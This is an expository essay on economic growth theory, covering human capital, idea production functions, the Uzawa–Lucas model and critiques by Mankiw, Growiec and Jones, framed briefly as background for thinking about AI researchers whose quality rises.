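# Human capital in growth theory as a precedent for AI researchers of rising quality

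## Skill, ideas and the difference between steady and explosive growth

In growth theory, economists try to explain why incomes rise over decades and centuries, and how fast. One of the main candidate explanations is human capital, which means productive skill. People who know more produce more and may also be better at discovering things, so one might expect a society that keeps adding to its skill to grow faster and faster. Economists usually test this idea on the United States, which they treat as a stand-in for the richest part of the world over the last century or so.

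American growth has instead been steady. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2015) puts income per person at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, in constant dollars, a nearly 17-fold rise, or about 2 percent a year. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) extends the series into the 2020s, and the same trend still fits. Even the Great Depression, which cut income per person by almost 20 percent in four years, barely shows in the long run, because by 1939 the economy was passing its old peak.

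Meanwhile, schooling nearly doubled, from just over 7 years for Americans born in 1880 to 13 years for those born in 1950. For those born later, the rise slowed and then almost stopped. If the growth rate had risen in proportion to schooling, it would have passed 3 percent.

U.S. growth was only roughly steady over a century of rising schooling, but it did not keep climbing. It averaged 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007, and *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) traces part of that increase to changes in how statisticians measure output. Since 1950 the rate has both risen and fallen, averaging 2.50 percent from 1950 to 1973 and 1.82 percent from then to 1995.

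### Skill stays in one person, ideas do not

*On the mechanics of economic development* (Lucas, 1988) defines a worker's human capital, h, as their general skill level, on a scale where one worker with skill 2 produces as much as two workers with skill 1. Quality can therefore substitute for quantity, and economists can measure a workforce in efficiency units by multiplying the number of people at each skill level by that skill and adding the results. A laboratory with ten researchers of skill 1 and five of skill 2 has twenty efficiency units, the same as a laboratory with twenty researchers of skill 1.

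Efficiency units assume that workers of different skill levels are perfectly interchangeable, which is only roughly true for ordinary work. Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy, whose findings Jones summarises, estimated an elasticity of substitution of around 1.4 between college and high-school graduates in the United States. This elasticity measures how easily employers can replace one group with the other, and it would be infinite if the two were perfectly interchangeable. Most growth models use efficiency units anyway because the mathematics is far simpler.

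The other ingredient is the stock of ideas, A, which is the accumulated useful knowledge that raises productivity. Ideas differ from skill in that everyone can use the same idea at once. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) compared a design for a new product with the ability to add. Once an engineer has drawn up the design, copying it costs almost nothing, and any number of factories can use it. The ability to add is tied to one person, who cannot be in two places at once. Training a second person costs as much as training the first, and each person's skill is lost when they die.

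This affects returns to scale, as Romer showed with the example of a disk-drive maker. If the firm doubles its factories and workers, it produces twice as much storage using the same design. If it also doubles the engineering hours behind the design, and so gets a drive with 50% more capacity, its output triples, which means that doubling every input more than doubles output. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. Fernald and Jones contrast ideas with farm machinery, since one more tractor benefits one farmer while one more idea may benefit everybody.

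### Where new ideas come from

People find ideas by looking for them, and growth economists compress that process into a single equation, the idea production function. In the form that Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses, and leaving out a constant, it is:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort. If counted in efficiency units, it rises when more people do research or when the same people get better at it.

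The duplication parameter, λ, determines how much faster new ideas arrive when research effort rises. At λ = 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of new ideas. If researchers often duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. At λ = 0.5, doubling research effort raises the rate by only about 41 percent.

The difficulty parameter, β, governs how quickly further proportional improvements get harder as ideas pile up. At β = 0 they do not get harder at all. At β = 1, a doubling of the stock halves the growth rate that a given effort can deliver, and at β = 3 it cuts that rate to an eighth. (Some papers write φ for 1 − β, which carries the same information.)

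Computer chips are a good worked example because both sides of the equation are measurable. From 1971 to 2010, the number of transistors on a chip grew a steady 35 percent a year, doubling about every two years, while the research effort behind that growth rose 18-fold. If λ is 1, A^β must also have grown about 18-fold while A went through nearly twenty doublings, which gives a β of about 0.2. For the American economy as a whole, Jones puts β at about 3, again with λ at 1. That figure is less reliable than the one for chips, because official counts probably miss a lot of research, such as the work of starting a new firm.

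### One exponent, three kinds of growth

Whether growth fades, holds steady or runs away depends on how strongly a quantity feeds its own increase. Take any quantity x, and suppose its increase per year depends on its present size:

dx/dt = c·x^p

In the equation dx/dt = c·x^p, dx/dt is the speed at which x rises, c is a constant and p is the exponent. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, c·x^(p−1). If p is below 1, this rate falls as x rises. If p is exactly 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the rate increases as x rises, and growth is explosive.

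Set c at 0.02 and start x at 1, so that growth begins at 2 percent a year in every case.

| Exponent p | x after 50 years | Growth rate then | x after 100 years | Growth rate then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.3% | 4 | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 2.7 | 1.9% | 6.7 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.0% | 7.4 | 2.0% |
| 1.05 | 2.8 | 2.1% | 8.2 | 2.2% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 4.0% | infinite | infinite |

The infinity in the bottom row follows from the equation. With p at 1.5, x takes 50 years to quadruple, then 25 years to quadruple again, then 12.5. Each step takes half as long as the one before, so the infinite series of steps takes 100 years in total. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, distinguished this from ordinary unlimited growth, in which a quantity eventually passes every bound but need not "exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

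No economy will produce infinite output. Groth (2016) derives all three patterns from one equation in the lecture note *Robustness issues and scale effects*, but excludes the explosive case because it could describe reality only for a while. The sensible reading is that growth accelerates until it reaches a limit the equation leaves out, such as land, energy or the time it takes to build things.

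In the middle rows of the table, exponents of 0.95 and 1.05 produce growth rates of 1.8 and 2.2 percent after a century, a gap no bigger than the differences between periods of American history. So 150 years of steady American growth cannot show that the true exponent is 1, though it is strong evidence against anything like 1.5, at least for a process that ran undisturbed through the period. Solow made a similar point about physical capital. If a tenth of output is invested, output starts equal to the capital stock and the exponent is 1.05, output becomes infinite in about 200 years, yet he thought so small a departure from 1 might be impossible to detect in data.

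Solow took this as a reason to distrust any theory that needs an exponent of exactly 1, since that value would occur only by extraordinary luck. Jones, in a handbook chapter on growth and ideas, accepted the arithmetic but replied that the complaint applies to every model with lasting exponential growth, including older ones in which technology improves at a constant rate for no stated reason. On that view, the useful question is which quantity might plausibly have an exponent near 1. Physical capital is a poor candidate, because its share of income suggests a value nearer 1/3. Jones chooses population, because twice as many people have roughly twice as many children. Jones's position seems better than Solow's, though it requires evidence about each particular quantity.

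The exponent for skill, written θ, is the returns to existing skill. It measures how much a person's existing skill helps them produce more of it. Lucas set θ to 1, so his model keeps growing through learning alone.

Multiplying both sides of the equation for new ideas by A, with research effort held fixed, shows that the yearly increase in A is proportional to A^(1−β), so p equals 1 − β. If β is 0, constant research effort sustains constant growth, and economists call the model fully endogenous. If β is above 0, growth slows toward zero unless research effort keeps growing, and the model is semi-endogenous. Jones's β of 3 gives a p of −2, far below the values above 1 that produce explosive growth.

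Ideas and researcher skill can also reinforce each other. The parameter χ measures how strongly the stock of ideas speeds up the production of skill. If χ = 0, a year of training adds the same amount of skill whatever the state of science. When χ is large enough, better ideas make better researchers, who find more ideas, and both can grow explosively even though neither would alone.

### Level effects, growth effects and balanced growth

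Lucas insisted on distinguishing level effects from growth effects, which even careful discussions of growth tend to blur. A level effect raises income once, possibly after a long transition, and leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. A growth effect raises the growth rate permanently. For example, a saver earning 2 percent a year who receives a single bonus worth a tenth of the balance will always have 10 percent more than without it. If the rate rises to 3 percent instead, after a century the saver will have more than two and a half times what the old rate would have given.

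A balanced growth path is a state in which every variable in a model grows at a constant rate, though not necessarily the same one. A town would be on such a path if, every year, its population and housing stock grew by 1 percent and its house prices rose by 3 percent. In the equation for new ideas, growth is balanced only when rising effort exactly offsets rising difficulty, so A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of R. If λ is 1 and β is 3, research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep ideas growing by 1 percent.

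In practice the two kinds of effect are hard to tell apart. Lucas gave the example of a country that removes an inefficiency that lowers its output by 5 percent, a gain he considered enormous. If the gain is spread over ten years, it adds half a percentage point to annual growth during that decade, after which growth returns to its earlier rate. Someone with data from only those ten years would see faster growth but could not tell that it was temporary.

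A long series of level effects can look like a balanced growth path. Jones's handbook chapter illustrates this with an economy that invests a larger share of its income every year. Each increase alone would raise growth temporarily, but a steady succession of increases can hold growth at a constant rate above its long-run value until the share can rise no further. American schooling rose similarly, by a little under one year per decade for about 75 years. If each added year of schooling raises output by a similar percentage, a steady rise in schooling contributes steadily to growth and gives no reason to expect acceleration. Fernald and Jones therefore warn against reading the straight line as proof that the United States is on a balanced growth path.

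### When growth did accelerate

The straight line covers only the last century and a half, but growth sped up a great deal over a longer span. Jones (2015) reports that income per person in Western Europe and the United States together grew by 0.15 percent a year between 1500 and 1820, 1.24 percent between 1820 and 1900, and 1.94 percent between 1900 and 2006.

Several of the models that Jones reviews explain accelerating growth with a loop between people and ideas. Suppose a small early population needs 1,000 years to find a useful idea. The idea raises the food supply, more children survive, and the limited supply of land eventually pulls living standards back down. But the population is now larger, so the next idea takes only 800 years. As long as ideas raise output by enough to outweigh the shortage of land, each turn of the loop takes less time than the last.

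The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. Ideas kept raising incomes, but higher incomes no longer brought a matching increase in the number of people who might find new ideas. Jones (2021) asks whether growth in the quality of researchers could replace growth in their number, and concludes that for humans it probably cannot, because schooling raises a researcher's skill by a limited amount.

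AI systems that do research might restore the feedback loop between ideas and researchers, this time through the quality of the researchers instead of the birth rate. Could researchers whose quality is a product of research affect growth differently from educated people?

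## The Uzawa–Lucas model of growth through learning

In the Uzawa–Lucas model, the best-known model of growth through rising skill, people divide their time between working and studying. Studying raises their skill, and rising skill keeps incomes growing indefinitely. The model contains no researchers. The Japanese economist Hirofumi Uzawa published a first version in 1965, and Lucas reworked it in the 1980s.

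Uzawa and Lucas both started from Solow's 1956 model, in which output depends on labour, physical capital (machines and buildings) and a level of technology that rises at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. This trend largely determines how fast income per person grows in the long run. A country that saves more ends up richer, but it does not keep growing faster. Critics complained that the model left the main cause of growth unexplained. Solow conceded that they had a point, but added that nobody could have meant to deny that firms spend on innovation in the hope of profit.

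Uzawa made the productivity trend depend on people's choices. In his model, workers either make goods or teach, and productivity rises faster when more of them teach. In *An Interview with Hirofumi Uzawa* (Okuno-Fujiwara and Shell, 2008), he called his model with endogenous technological progress a "mere extension" of Solow's.

Lucas wanted to answer a bigger question, why incomes and growth rates differ so much between countries. In 1980, by the World Bank's figures, income per person was $240 in India and averaged $10,000 in the industrial market economies. Between 1960 and 1980, income per person grew by 1.4 percent a year in India and 7.0 percent in South Korea. At those rates, incomes double every 50 years in India and every 10 in South Korea.

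An unexplained technology trend does little to account for gaps like these. Lucas argued that useful knowledge in general belongs to everyone, so people who call Japan more technologically advanced than China must mean that particular people in Japan know more. What people know depends partly on how they have chosen to spend their time. Theodore Schultz and Gary Becker had already developed the theory of human capital to explain such choices, and Lucas built it into a growth model.

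Solow's model also predicts capital flows that do not happen. If every country has the same technology, machines are scarcest in poor countries and should earn the most there, so all new investment should go there until the gap closes. Textile firms did shift production from New England to South Carolina, where labour was cheaper. Lucas asked why it was not even more profitable to move to Mexico.

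Lucas admitted that nobody can measure a society's human capital directly. If the concept only accounted for economic growth, economists might as well call it "factor X". But it also helps to explain how people divide their time and how their earnings change over their lives. Economists can therefore test a theory of whole economies against evidence about individuals, which they cannot do when the theory simply assumes a trend in technology.

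### The two equations

The first equation describes how an economy makes goods:

Y = A × K^α × (u·h·N)^(1−α) × h_a^γ

Y is output, K is physical capital, N is the number of workers, h is each worker's skill, and u is the share of their non-leisure time that they spend working. The product u·h·N is the workforce in efficiency units, counting only time spent working. The exponent α is capital's share of national income, about a quarter in the American data Lucas used. He held A, the level of technology, constant, so any lasting growth in income per person has to come from rising skill.

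The last term is the external effect of human capital. h_a is the average skill in the economy, and γ measures how much a higher average raises everyone's output beyond what each worker's own skill contributes. Lucas observed that we learn most of what we know from other people and pay only a few of them for it. With α at 0.25 and γ at 0.417, the value he eventually reached, a 10 percent rise in everyone's skill raises output by about 7 percent through the workers' own productivity and by another 4 percent through the higher average.

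The second equation describes how people produce skill:

dh/dt = δ·h·(1 − u)

The term 1 − u is the share of time spent studying, and δ is the rate at which skill grows with full-time study. If δ is 0.05, full-time study raises skill by 5 percent a year and half-time study by 2.5 percent. These percentages are the same for beginners and experts. Growth keeps going because the gain from an hour of study rises in proportion to skill, so someone with a skill of 100 gains a hundred times as much as someone with a skill of 1.

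Uzawa's version differs from Lucas's more than economists usually notice. Sasakura (2022) points out in *How Uzawa differs from Lucas* that people in Uzawa's model choose between a job making goods and a job in education, while people in Lucas's choose between working and going to school. Uzawa also left out the external effect and assumed that people care only about the discounted total of their consumption, not how it is spread over time.

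Because people in Uzawa's model are that indifferent to timing, they would gain by postponing consumption forever if skill could grow faster than they discount the future. The highest possible growth rate of skill must therefore be below the discount rate minus the population growth rate. In Lucas's model it must be above that figure, because otherwise nobody would find study worthwhile. Sasakura concludes that the two models cannot describe the same economy. Most later work uses Lucas's version.

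### Choosing between work and study

An hour of study costs an hour's pay but raises the student's pay in every later hour of work. To compare the cost with the gain, suppose there is no external effect or population growth, δ is 0.05, and a person spends 82 percent of their time working and 18 percent studying. If they study one extra hour this year and one hour less next year, their skill returns to its old path.

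Workers who study for an extra hour this year lose one hour's pay. Next year they can study for an hour less and work instead, and that hour pays 0.9 percent more because their skill has grown at its usual rate (0.05 × 0.18). They also earn more during the rest of next year's working time because the extra study has made them more skilled, which adds 4.1 percent of an hour's pay (0.05 × 0.82). The total gain is 5 percent, which is δ. Changing the split between work and study changes the two parts but not their sum.

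So study yields a return of δ a year, however skilled the student already is. But each additional machine per worker adds less output than the one before, so people build machines until the return on them falls to the return on study. Arnold (1997), in *Stability of the Steady-State Equilibrium in the Uzawa-Lucas Model*, shows that the interest rate settles at δ plus the rate of population growth.

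How much people study then depends on their patience. Economists describe it with a discount rate, ρ, the yearly rate at which people mark down future well-being, and with σ, which measures how strongly they prefer even consumption to consumption that starts low and rises. In Arnold's version, which has no external effect, income per person grows in the long run at the rate

(δ − ρ)/σ

With δ at 0.05, ρ at 0.03 and σ at 2, growth is 1 percent a year, and people spend 20 percent of their time studying. If ρ falls to 0.02, so that people care more about the future, growth rises to 1.5 percent and study time to 30 percent. If instead δ rises to 0.06 and ρ stays at 0.03, growth is also 1.5 percent, but people spend only 25 percent of their time studying, because they learn more from each hour. If ρ exceeded δ, people would not study, and growth would stop.

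In Solow's model, greater patience has only a level effect, because the extra saving goes into machines, which have diminishing returns. In the Uzawa–Lucas model it has a growth effect, because people can also save by studying, which does not have diminishing returns. Sasakura (2023), in *Optimal Schooling for Economic Growth*, tested how well such results hold when skill decays over time and extra study hours have diminishing returns. Patience and a higher δ still raise growth, even when a higher δ leads people to study less. Slower decay also raises growth considerably, from about 4 percent to about 6 percent in one numerical example where the yearly loss of skill falls from 5 percent to 1 percent.

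Once people have settled on a constant division of their time, the economy is on a balanced growth path. Skill grows at the constant rate δ(1 − u). More skill makes machines more productive, so people invest more, and physical capital grows along with skill. Without the external effect, skill, capital and consumption per person all grow at the same rate. With it, capital and consumption per person grow faster than skill, by the factor

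(1 − α + γ)/(1 − α)

because each rise in skill now raises output by more than the workers' own contribution.

Arnold proved that, without the external effect, an economy that does not start on this path will always approach it. If machines are scarce relative to skill at the start, wages are low and machines earn a high return. People build more machines, so the return falls and wages rise until both reach their long-run values. Xie showed in 1994, in work that Sasakura summarises, that an economy with a strong external effect may instead have a range of possible paths from the same starting point, contrary to what Lucas had conjectured.

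The balanced path fits some of the facts about countries. A country that starts with half as much skill and half as much physical capital as another stays half as rich. Physical capital earns the same return in both countries in the long run, so investors have no reason to move it to the poorer one. But if the external effect is positive, workers have a reason to move to the richer country, because a worker of given skill earns more where the people around them are more skilled. Lucas thought this matched the real-world pressure to migrate. The model cannot explain why South Korea grew five times as fast as India, since in the long run every country with the same δ and the same preferences grows at the same rate.

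### Why people study too little

The external effect also means that people study less than would be best for everyone. Someone deciding whether to study compares the pay they would lose now with the extra pay they would earn later. Their study also raises the average skill, and with it everyone else's output, but they ignore this effect because nobody pays them for it and one person among millions cannot noticeably change the average. With α at 0.25 and γ at 0.417, the effect they ignore accounts for just over a third of the total gain in output from higher skill.

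Lucas therefore worked out two growth rates for skill. The equilibrium rate is what results when everyone takes the average as given. The efficient rate is what a planner would choose who counted the benefits to everybody. When σ is 1 the difference between them has a simple form:

efficient rate − equilibrium rate = γ/(1 − α + γ) × (ρ − n)

where n is the rate of population growth. Without an external effect the difference is zero. It is also close to zero if ρ is barely above n, because people who hardly discount the future already study almost all the time, and a planner could not ask for much more. Governments could in principle close the gap with taxes and subsidies, and Sasakura cites a 2003 paper by Gómez that derives a fiscal policy which does so.

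### What happens when the exponent is not 1

Lucas began with a more general equation for skill and narrowed it down afterwards. In the notation used here, it is:

dh/dt = h^θ × G(1 − u)

G is any function that rises with study time and equals zero when nobody studies. The exponent θ measures the returns to existing skill. Lucas wrote that everything hinges on how one chooses this equation. The growth rate of skill is h^(θ−1) × G(1 − u).

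If θ is below 1, that rate must eventually fall towards zero. Even full-time study can't prevent this, because it can raise G no higher than G(1), while h^(θ−1) keeps shrinking as h grows. Suppose θ is 0.5 and full-time study raises skill by 5 percent a year when h is 1. When h reaches 4, it adds only 2.5 percent a year, and when h reaches 100, it adds 0.5 percent. Such a model would need a separate technology trend to sustain growth, and Lucas saw no point in it because it would only complicate Solow's model.

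If θ is exactly 1, as Uzawa and Lucas assumed, h drops out of the growth rate, and constant study gives constant growth.

If θ is above 1, growth is explosive even if people never increase their hours of study, as follows from the rule for dx/dt = c·x^p. Solow pointed out that Lucas had warned only about exponents slightly below 1 and had not noticed the problem with exponents slightly above 1.

How soon the effect of θ becomes noticeable depends on the starting growth rate. Suppose skill grows at first by 0.9 percent a year, the American figure that Lucas used, and study time stays fixed. With θ at 1.5, the rate reaches about 1.6 percent after a century, and skill becomes infinite after about 220 years. With θ at 1.05, the rate after a century is still only 0.94 percent. With θ at 0.5, it has fallen to about 0.6 percent. The effect takes longer to appear when growth starts slowly, so a century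 of steadily rising skill would rule out fewer values of θ than a century of steady growth in something that grows at 2 percent.

The case for setting θ at exactly 1 was thin. By Lucas's own account, Uzawa's assumption was appealing because it allowed growth to continue without any outside source, which is more a reason to find it useful than to believe it. Sherwin Rosen had shown in 1976 that an equation with θ at 1 is consistent with data on individual earnings, and Lucas argued that people learn less as they age because they have fewer years left in which to profit, not because learning gets harder. But values a little above or below 1 would probably fit the earnings data too.

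Lucas ran into the same difficulty when he turned from schooling to learning on the job. In a second model, people become more skilled at producing a good by producing it, and they learn faster with some goods than with others. Countries that specialise in the goods with faster learning grow faster, so this model can give South Korea and India different growth rates. But workers who make any one product learn quickly at first, then slowly, then not at all. Lucas still kept the exponent at 1 because he meant the equation to represent a world in which firms keep introducing new products and the skill gained on old products carries over to new ones. Learning as a whole would then avoid the diminishing returns that set in on each product. He gave no evidence on how much skill carries over, although the growth rate depends on it.

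### Fitting the model to American data

Lucas calibrated the model with Edward Denison's figures for the United States between 1909 and 1957. Output grew by 2.9 percent a year and physical capital by 2.4 percent. Because the two grow equally fast in the model, he took a figure in between, 2.7 percent, and subtracted the 1.3 percent growth in hours worked to get growth in consumption per person of 1.4 percent a year. Labour received about three quarters of national income, and net investment was a tenth of output. Denison estimated that skill grew by 0.9 percent a year, based mainly on schooling and on how pay varied with it.

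The size of the external effect, γ, can be calculated from how much faster consumption per person grew than skill. The ratio of the two growth rates was 1.4/0.9, or about 1.556. In the model that ratio equals (0.75 + γ)/0.75, so γ is about 0.417.

The value of δ follows from the condition that study and physical capital earn the same return. Given the share of output that Americans invested, the model implies a return on physical capital of 6.75 percent a year. Population growth contributes 1.3 percentage points of the return on study, because a growing family can apply what it has learned through more workers. The external effect contributes another half a point, because it raises the pay for any given level of skill each year. The remainder is about 5 percentage points, so δ is 0.05.

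If full-time study would raise skill by 5 percent a year and skill grows by 0.9 percent, people spend 18 percent of their time studying, since 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009. They work the other 82 percent, so u is 0.82. This share is calculated from the growth rates, not measured directly.

Lucas then calculated how fast skill and consumption would grow if people took the external effect into account. He could not estimate ρ and σ separately from his data, so he gave results for three values of σ.

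| | Growth of skill | Share of time working | Growth of consumption per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to U.S. data | 0.9% | 0.82 | 1.4% |
| Efficient, σ = 1 | 2.4% | 0.52 | 3.7% |
| Efficient, σ = 2 | 1.6% | 0.68 | 2.5% |
| Efficient, σ = 3 | 1.4% | 0.72 | 2.2% |

With σ at 1, Americans should have spent nearly half their time learning, almost three times as much as they did, and their consumption would have grown more than two percentage points a year faster. At higher values of σ, people are less willing to give up consumption now for more later, so the gap is smaller, but even with σ at 3, consumption would have grown by 2.2 percent a year instead of 1.4.

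These would be enormous gains, but there is little reason to believe the figures. They depend on γ, which is estimated only from a gap of half a percentage point between two growth rates. Lucas showed that one could equally well set γ to zero and assume that skill grew by the full 1.4 percent a year, with 0.9 points coming from schooling and 0.5 from other learning, such as training at work. People would then spend 28 percent of their time learning, which would be the optimal amount. He also had to assume that American education subsidies did not affect how much people studied, on the grounds that most of the money paid for early schooling that nearly everyone would have had anyway.

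Another problem with the efficient rates is that they treat the whole country as one family planning its consumption for ever. Ramsey devised this construction to describe an idealised policymaker. Solow saw "no redeeming social value" in using it to describe an actual capitalist economy.

Lucas concluded very little from the exercise about what the United States should do. His model, he wrote, had "exactly the same ability to fit" the American data as Solow's, in which no such inefficiency exists. To produce growth of 1.4 percent in consumption per person, Solow's model requires technology to improve by 1.05 percent a year. Lucas's model gets the same 1.05 percent from skill growth of 0.9 percent multiplied by an exponent of 0.75 + 0.417. A model that attributed part of the 1.05 percent to technology and the rest to skill would fit equally well, so a good fit to American growth is not evidence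 that learning caused it.

Lucas did not know whether other evidence could show how plausible an external effect of about 0.4 is, but he thought cities were the place to look. Land is far cheaper outside cities, so firms and workers who pay city rents must be getting something in return, most obviously the company of other skilled people. He took this idea from the writer Jane Jacobs and pointed to New York's garment, financial and diamond districts, where people in the same trade learn from one another much as academics do. Rents might one day be used to measure the external effect, as pay differences are used to measure the value of schooling, but that would require a more detailed theory than he had.

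Some of what the model counts as an external effect of skill may instead be technological progress. It takes skilled people to find a new mathematical result, but the result soon becomes common property. Lucas thought such discoveries fitted better in A, the level of technology, which he had held constant. He kept h_a for what people learn from those around them. But a national growth rate does not separate the two, so the 0.417 may include a good deal of both.

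## Why more schooling may raise income only once

In Lucas's model, an hour of study always adds the same percentage to a person's skill, so an economy keeps growing as long as its people keep studying. Several economists doubt that real skill behaves this way. People have only a few decades to learn, and their children have to start again. If each generation starts from the same place, a country that doubles its schooling will become richer but will not grow faster permanently.

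### Skill dies with its owner

Econ-ARK's *The Lucas Growth Model* recounts an objection that Gregory Mankiw raised in 1995. Mankiw distinguished knowledge, which textbooks and journals contain, from human capital, the part of that knowledge that people have learned by studying. A society may be able to add to its written knowledge indefinitely, but each person has limited years to study and so can reach only a limited level of skill. More years of schooling can therefore prolong an economy's transition to its long-run path, but they cannot keep it growing forever.

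The Johns Hopkins economists think that h, the human capital in Lucas's model, fits neither of Mankiw's categories, individual skill and general knowledge. It isn't individual skill because it rises without limit, which no one's skill can do. It isn't general knowledge because people in the model study for their own return, and any one person contributes only a trivial share of what humanity knows. The economists would rather use the model to ask how much people should study than to explain how economies grow.

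Lucas had seen the problem in 1988. He noted that if every member of a family learned according to his equation but passed nothing on, the family's total skill would stay constant. For it to grow, each new member has to start at a level "proportional to (not equal to!)" the one that older members have reached. For example, if children start with a skill of 1 when their elders have 10, they must start with 2 when their elders have 20. Lucas saw this as an instance of the general fact that building up skill is "a social activity". He offered no evidence that starting levels do rise in proportion, and he treated the step from mortal individuals to an immortal family as a digression and did not pursue it.

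In *Human Capital, Aggregation, and Growth*, Jakub Growiec (2009) of the Warsaw School of Economics let each person learn by Lucas's equation, with θ set to 1, but gave every newborn the same starting skill whatever the year. A person's skill then depends on their age and not on when they were born. As long as the proportions of young and old stay the same, average skill does too, even though everyone improves throughout their life.

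The simplest case has a constant birth rate, b, and the same risk of death at every age. If each person's skill grows at the rate g, then

average skill = h₀ × b/(b − g)

where h₀ is skill at birth. With b at 2 percent a year and g at 1 percent, average skill is twice h₀. If people study harder and g rises to 1.2 percent, the average climbs to 2.5 times h₀ and stops there. This formula holds only if b is above g, and its exact shape depends on the unrealistic assumption about death. The constancy of average skill does not, since Growiec proves it for any pattern of survival.

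Growth returns if people learn enough from those around them. Growiec's second equation, in the notation used here, is

dh/dt = δ·(1 − u)·h^ε·h_a^(1−ε)

where 1 − u is study time, h_a is the average skill in the society and ε is the weight of a person's own skill in their learning. If ε is 1, other people's skill makes no difference and the average stagnates. If ε is 0, all learning comes from others, and average skill grows at δ(1 − u) − b, which is the rate of learning minus the rate at which unskilled newborns dilute the average.

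Growiec cites estimates that put ε between 0.75 and 0.8. At those values, average skill grows only if the learning rate, δ(1 − u), is more than about 1.8 to 1.9 times the birth rate. With a birth rate of 1.5 percent, people of average skill would have to increase their skill by more than about 2.7 to 2.9 percent a year throughout their lives for average skill to grow at all. For it to grow by 0.9 percent a year, Lucas's figure for the United States, the learning rate would have to be about 3.7 percent with ε at 0.75. Lucas needed a learning rate of only 0.9 percent because the family in his model is immortal and loses no skill to death.

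Schooling alone probably falls short of this. Growiec cites standard estimates that a year of school raises pay by 6 to 10 percent. Thirteen years of school at 10 percent each, spread over a 75-year life, come to about 1.7 percent a year, so learning at work would have to supply the rest.

The average skill of a society might affect how much each person learns in two ways. The more obvious is that knowledge spills over from family, neighbours and everyone else. The other is public education. If families pay for schooling out of their own wages, spending on each pupil rises only with the family's own skill, and average skill still stagnates, even if parents leave bequests. If the government taxes everyone at a fixed rate and spends the same amount on each person, that spending rises with average skill, and the equation takes the same form as it does with spillovers. Growiec thought his model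 too simple to show how large this effect is. Private schools may also have some of this effect if they pool money from families with different levels of skill.

Direct evidence on whether one person's schooling benefits other people is mixed. Growiec cites one study that found these benefits negligible and a review that suggested they might add 6 to 8 percentage points to the return on schooling.

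Mortality does not rule out growth through learning, but it makes the conditions stricter. Lasting growth still requires an exponent of exactly 1, and that assumption needs a justification. In Growiec's equation, the two exponents, ε and 1 − ε, add up to 1, so the assumption now applies to the society instead of the individual. If they added up to 0.9, the growth of average skill would again fade away.

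### The same lesson for every generation

Labour economists usually describe schooling with a formula named after Jacob Mincer:

h = e^(m·s)

Here s is years of schooling and m is the Mincerian return, the proportional rise in earnings from one more year. Assuming skill rises in the same proportion, an m of 0.06 means that each extra year raises skill by about 6 percent. But if everyone gets the same amount of schooling as their parents did, skill stays the same from one generation to the next.

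In Lucas's model with δ at 0.05, raising study time from 10 to 20 percent permanently lifts the growth of skill from 0.5 to 1 percent a year. In Mincer's formula with m at 0.06, doubling schooling from 7 to 14 years produces a one-time increase in skill, by a factor of about 1.5. The table gives skill as a multiple of its level without the change, assuming that in Mincer's case the better-schooled generation replaces the old workforce within 50 years.

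| Years after the change | Lucas | Mincer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 12 | 1.5 |

Mincer's formula, which has only a level effect, gives a larger gain than Lucas's version for about the first 84 years.

The two formulas give the same result for any single person. Under Lucas's equation, someone who studies full time for s years multiplies their initial skill by e^(δ·s), which is Mincer's formula with δ in place of m. Growiec derives Mincer's formula this way. The formulas differ in where the next generation starts. More schooling has a level effect if children always start with the same skill, but a growth effect if they start with skill proportional to their elders'.

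Surveys that compare the pay of people with different amounts of schooling cannot settle whether more schooling raises income only once, because everyone in them is alive at the same time. Sherwin Rosen found that individual earnings are consistent with θ at 1, which supported Lucas's account of how one person learns. But growth also depends on what that person passes on to the next generation, so the finding helped Lucas less than it might seem.

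Growiec warns that Mincer's formula may hold for every individual but not for a whole country, because people of different ages have had different amounts of time to learn, and averaging over them breaks the simple relationship between schooling and the logarithm of skill. Growth economists often ignore this, and Growiec names Jones's handbook chapter as an example. The factor of 1.5 is therefore more reliable for an adult who has finished school than for a population average.

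### Better researchers instead of more researchers

Semi-endogenous models require research effort to keep growing. A fixed number of researchers could meet that requirement if their skill grew exponentially. Jones doubted that human skill could grow that way, and his reasoning depends on the choice between the two formulas.

A constant amount of schooling could keep raising productivity under Lucas's equation but not under Mincer's. In Jones's example, each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, and each generation of researchers gets 20 years. They are more than twice as productive as people with no education, but no more productive than the researchers before them.

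By Jones's figures for the American economy, research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep ideas growing by 1 percent. If the number of researchers is fixed and m is 0.06, each year's new researchers need half a year more schooling than the previous year's, which adds up to an extra decade in school after 20 years. Doubling their schooling once, from 7 to 14 years, would eventually make the stock of ideas only about 15 percent larger than it would otherwise be, because 15 percent more ideas make further progress about 1.5 times as hard.

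Jones then wrote one equation that covers both cases. In the notation used here, with d for the rate at which skill decays, it is

dh/dt = δ·(1 − u)·h^θ − d·h

If θ is below 1 and study time is constant, skill settles at the level where learning just replaces what people forget. More study raises that level but does not produce lasting growth. If θ is exactly 1, skill keeps growing as long as people learn faster than they forget.

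The change from one case to the other is more gradual than this suggests. Suppose that δ is 0.05, skill decays by 1 percent a year, and people spend 20 percent of their time studying, which is just enough to keep h at 1. If they double their study time to 40 percent, skill at first grows by 1 percent a year, whatever the value of θ.

| θ | Skill after 100 years | Skill after 500 years | Eventual skill |
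|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 28 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | unlimited |

When θ is 0.9, more study has only a level effect, but that effect is a thousandfold increase spread over many centuries. For the first hundred years, it is hard to distinguish from a permanent rise in the growth rate. To show that skill is unimportant for growth over the periods people care about, it is therefore not enough to show that θ differs from 1, because θ would have to be well below 1.

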